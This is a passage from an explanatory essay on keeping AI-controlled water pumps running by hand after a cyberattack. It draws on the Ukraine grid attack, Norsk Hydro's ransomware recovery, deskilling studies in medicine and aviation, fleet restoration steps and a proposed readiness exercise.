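Suppose a crew needs 90 minutes to reach a substation and restore it. Thirteen crews could restore 50 substations in six hours, but they would need about 58 hours to restore 500. Attackers can expand an attack faster than crews can restore substations. Lee and Conway estimate that the 2015 attack took 20 people about 45 minutes, and that software the same attackers used in Ukraine a year later could do such work in 45 seconds. Marty Edwards, who then ran the US government's emergency team for industrial systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a company in one small region than for one spread across several states.

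Whether crews can take over by hand depends as much on the kind of work as on the amount. A breaker stays closed once somebody closes it. The Ukrainian attackers also hit only the local networks, so power stations and the long-distance grid could keep matching supply with demand. If an AI model were adjusting thousands of batteries and car chargers every second, no crew could replace it. The operator would need simpler automation on each device, or would have to disconnect the devices and manage without them.

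The operators of a more automated grid could probably reconnect customers by hand if they have kept the manual controls and enough crews, but people could not replace every automatic function.

American experts disagreed about how much to spend on manual operation. Michael Assante, who co-wrote the SANS and E-ISAC study, and two colleagues argued for putting more people and non-programmable backup controls on the most important parts of the grid. Tom Fanning, then head of the electricity company Southern Company, said the industry could run manually because "We used to do it." Cris Thomas, a security strategist, said pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyber defence was "a step backward" and preferred better patches and safer code.

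Thomas is right that hand controls don't keep attackers out. But the Ukrainian companies had firewalls, antivirus software and a patching programme, according to Lee and Conway, and still had to send people out in trucks to work the controls by hand. Fanning's argument gets weaker every year, as the people who used to run equipment by hand retire.

### Norsk Hydro goes back to paper

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees and about 170 plants, had to work without most of its computers in March 2019. Briggs (2019) explains in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* that intruders had got in three months earlier through an infected email attachment from a real customer. They took over administrator accounts and used the company's own central servers to send out ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand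 money to unlock them. Controlling those servers gave them much the same reach as a compromised update channel.

The company shut down its network early on 19 March and refused to pay. Executives could not email a warning, so they handwrote signs telling staff not to connect or switch on any device, then texted photos of them to managers. Local print shops made copies. Some plants switched to manual work, and retired employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to come back.

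Output varied widely within the company. Its smelters and rolling mills produced at normal levels, with more manual operation. But Extruded Solutions, the division that makes aluminium parts for builders and carmakers, was running at about half its normal capacity on 22 March, Hydro (2019) reported. By 28 March, three of its four units averaged 80–85%, while the fourth, Building Systems, was at only 40–50%, according to Hydro. On 5 April, the three units averaged about 90% and Building Systems was at about 75%, Claims Journal (2019) reported.

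The difference probably came as much from the information each plant needed as from its machinery. A smelter makes the same metal every day, whereas an extrusion plant makes many shapes to order. Eivind Kallevik, the finance chief, said the critical problem was finding each customer's order and the recipe for making it, according to BusinessLive (2019). Without that information, workers who could run the machines did not know what to make. A pumping station operator would face a similar problem if the only record of how fast the pump should run at 7 a.m. were inside the AI controller.

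Norsk Hydro first estimated the cost of the first week at 300–350 million Norwegian kroner. It later put the total at around 800 million, or roughly $90 million at the time, so more than half the cost came after that week. Hydro said insurance covered some of it, including 187 million kroner recorded in the last quarter of 2019.

The company reported no safety incidents, and its staff already had emergency plans at each plant. But its machines had not been made to operate unsafely. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) advises operators to assume in their plans that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". The paper procedure for a pump should therefore begin with disconnecting the AI controller.

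### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence involving AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors at four Polish centres did without that help. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

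Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI (145 of 648). The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

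The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have caused the falls. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the gap with other patients, which nearly doubled the number of examinations in the study. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Some of the largest falls were at centres that had started with unusually high rates, which might have drifted back towards the average anyway.

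Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done with AI, also below the 28.4% they had managed before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors it had already made less attentive. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered the rates both with and without AI, which is another reason for caution.

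A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
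| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, and neither group was significantly worse after losing it. This trial is more relevant to a sudden failure because it followed the same doctors as they stopped using the AI, but it was too small to be conclusive. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors is consistent with a fall to about 23%, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

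The two results may both be right. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 27 years. The Polish doctors, who had AI on some days and not others, may have become less watchful rather than less skilled. If so, an operator might do worse in the first hour after losing the AI and then recover. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study and treated that evidence as an early signal.

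In a 2014 study of which skills fade, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to control the aircraft and scan the instruments, even if they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

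Manual skills can also fade without practice. In a 2016 simulator study of 126 airline pilots, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found that long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots. The two groups differ in other ways, such as the aircraft they fly, so lack of practice may not explain the whole gap.

No public study seems to have measured how well control-room staff run a plant by hand after years of AI control. The pilots are probably a better guide than the doctors because, like control-room staff, they supervise a machine that does the work. A pump operator would likely remember how to turn the speed dial, but might choose the wrong speed or fail to notice a broken gauge. Operators should therefore practice both operating the switch and deciding how to run the pump with the AI's recommendations hidden.

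### Restoring the fleet in order

While the utilities keep the water running, the pump company can start the repair. It should first isolate the update channel so that an intruder can't send anything else. That means taking the update server offline, blocking remote logins and telling utilities to unplug the network cable at each pump. SANS and E-ISAC advise companies to rehearse these steps, because an engineer who has never cut off remote access may not know what else will stop working. Before anyone erases the controllers, staff should copy the contents of a few for investigators.

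Next, the company has to work out which version it can trust. Even the version from before the failure may be unsafe, because intruders can be inside a company for months before they attack. They had been inside Norsk Hydro for three months, and inside the Ukrainian companies for more than six. Idaho National Laboratory thinks the first infected emails may have reached the Ukrainian companies 575 days before the blackout. If the pump company released a version every month, an intruder who had been inside for that long could have altered any of the last 19.

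The engineers should look for the last version from before the intrusion and compare it with a copy the intruders could not have reached. SANS and E-ISAC recommend keeping such copies of control programs and firmware in a vault, along with the hashes of installation files. If no recent version is clean, the company may have to train a new model from older data on new computers. That could take weeks, but the pumps can run on their simple controllers in the meantime. If the intruders might have copied the signing keys, the company must replace them.

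The company can then restore a test group of perhaps 100 pumps of every type. Technicians should erase both storage slots, install the clean package from a drive and check its hash. For the first two weeks, the model could run in shadow mode while the simple controller sets the speed. Engineers should repeat the laboratory tests with the clock set forward.

After that, the company can restore the rest in groups, connecting only repaired controllers to a cleaned network. Norsk Hydro's head of information systems, Jo De Vliegher, said the company had to clean the infected parts of its network before reopening the uninfected ones. Norsk Hydro checked every PC and server and rebuilt the encrypted ones from backups.

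The utilities should restore remote updates last, because attackers may try again during the repair. Ukrainian energy companies received a new wave of infected emails in January 2016, less than a month after the blackout. The utilities should keep their extra operators on call until the whole fleet has run normally for a while.

### How long the visits would take

If the controllers can't accept a remote repair, someone has to visit each one. Suppose 20,000 devices need a visit, and the company has 200 technicians who can each make eight visits a day:

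20,000 ÷ (200 × 8) = 12.5 working days

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Situation | Working days |
|---|---|
| Eight visits a day, and every repair works | 12.5 |
| One repair in ten fails and needs another visit | About 14 |
| Long drives allow only five visits a day | 20 |
| A remote repair works on 80% of the devices | 2.5 |
| 2,000 utilities each repair their own ten devices, at eight a day | 1.25 |

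The last row shows why training the utilities' own staff would help more than hiring a few extra technicians. CrowdStrike's customers also did most of their hands-on repairs themselves, which is how millions of computers were working again within ten days. To repair its pumps, each utility would need a clean software package on a drive and a way to check that the package is genuine.

Getting spare parts could take longer than the repair work. If every device needed a new controller and the company had 2,000 in stock, the technicians would use them all by the second morning. Viasat needed about a month to ship nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The company should therefore design the controller so that a technician can erase and reload it on site, and keep spares to replace controllers that no longer start.

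The order of visits also matters, because half the towns wait more than six days in a 12.5-day repair. Technicians should go first to pumps that can't run by hand or on the simple controller, starting with the towns that have the least water in their tanks.

### An exercise that would show readiness

A written plan is weak evidence that a company can do any of this. In 2016, US regulators reported that all nine electricity companies in a review had detailed plans for recovering from a widespread blackout, but the review still contained 102 pages of suggested improvements, according to E&E News. Many of the suggestions concerned whether the plans would work in practice and whether spare equipment would be available.

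The pump company and its customers could test whether the stations can run without the AI by disabling it on part of the real fleet. They might choose 200 pumps at random, each in a different town, and switch off their AI controllers for 24 hours, to cover the morning peak and a night shift. The utilities would know which week the test was planned for, but not the hour it would start. Staff would not be allowed to use the company's phone line, because it would be jammed in a real attack. At some stations, the organisers could leave a false but normal-looking pressure on the screen to see whether anyone checked the gauge.

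The first exercise should take place in a mild season, after a trial on one pump. An engineer at each site should be ready to restore normal control if the pressure falls too low. Later exercises could take place in summer, when demand is highest and mistakes matter more.

The organisers should record how long staff take to notice the failure, how long they then take to get the pump under control, and how much water each town receives compared with a similar day. They should set the pass marks beforehand, such as regaining control within two hours at every station and leaving no town without water.

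An average would be misleading. Suppose 190 stations take over within an hour, but the other ten need six hours and have only four hours of water in their tanks. Those ten towns each go without water for two hours, or 20 hours in total. Full service to all 200 towns for 24 hours would be 4,800 hours, so the company could truthfully report that it had kept 99.6% of service. The ten failures are the most useful result, because each one points to a missing person, a stuck switch or a procedure that nobody could follow.

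Even if all 200 stations passed, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.5%, with 95% confidence. In a fleet of 20,000, that would leave 300 towns without a working pump at once. The company should repeat the exercise every year with different pumps and shifts, and keep enough technicians and spare controllers for about 300 stations until the results justify a smaller number.
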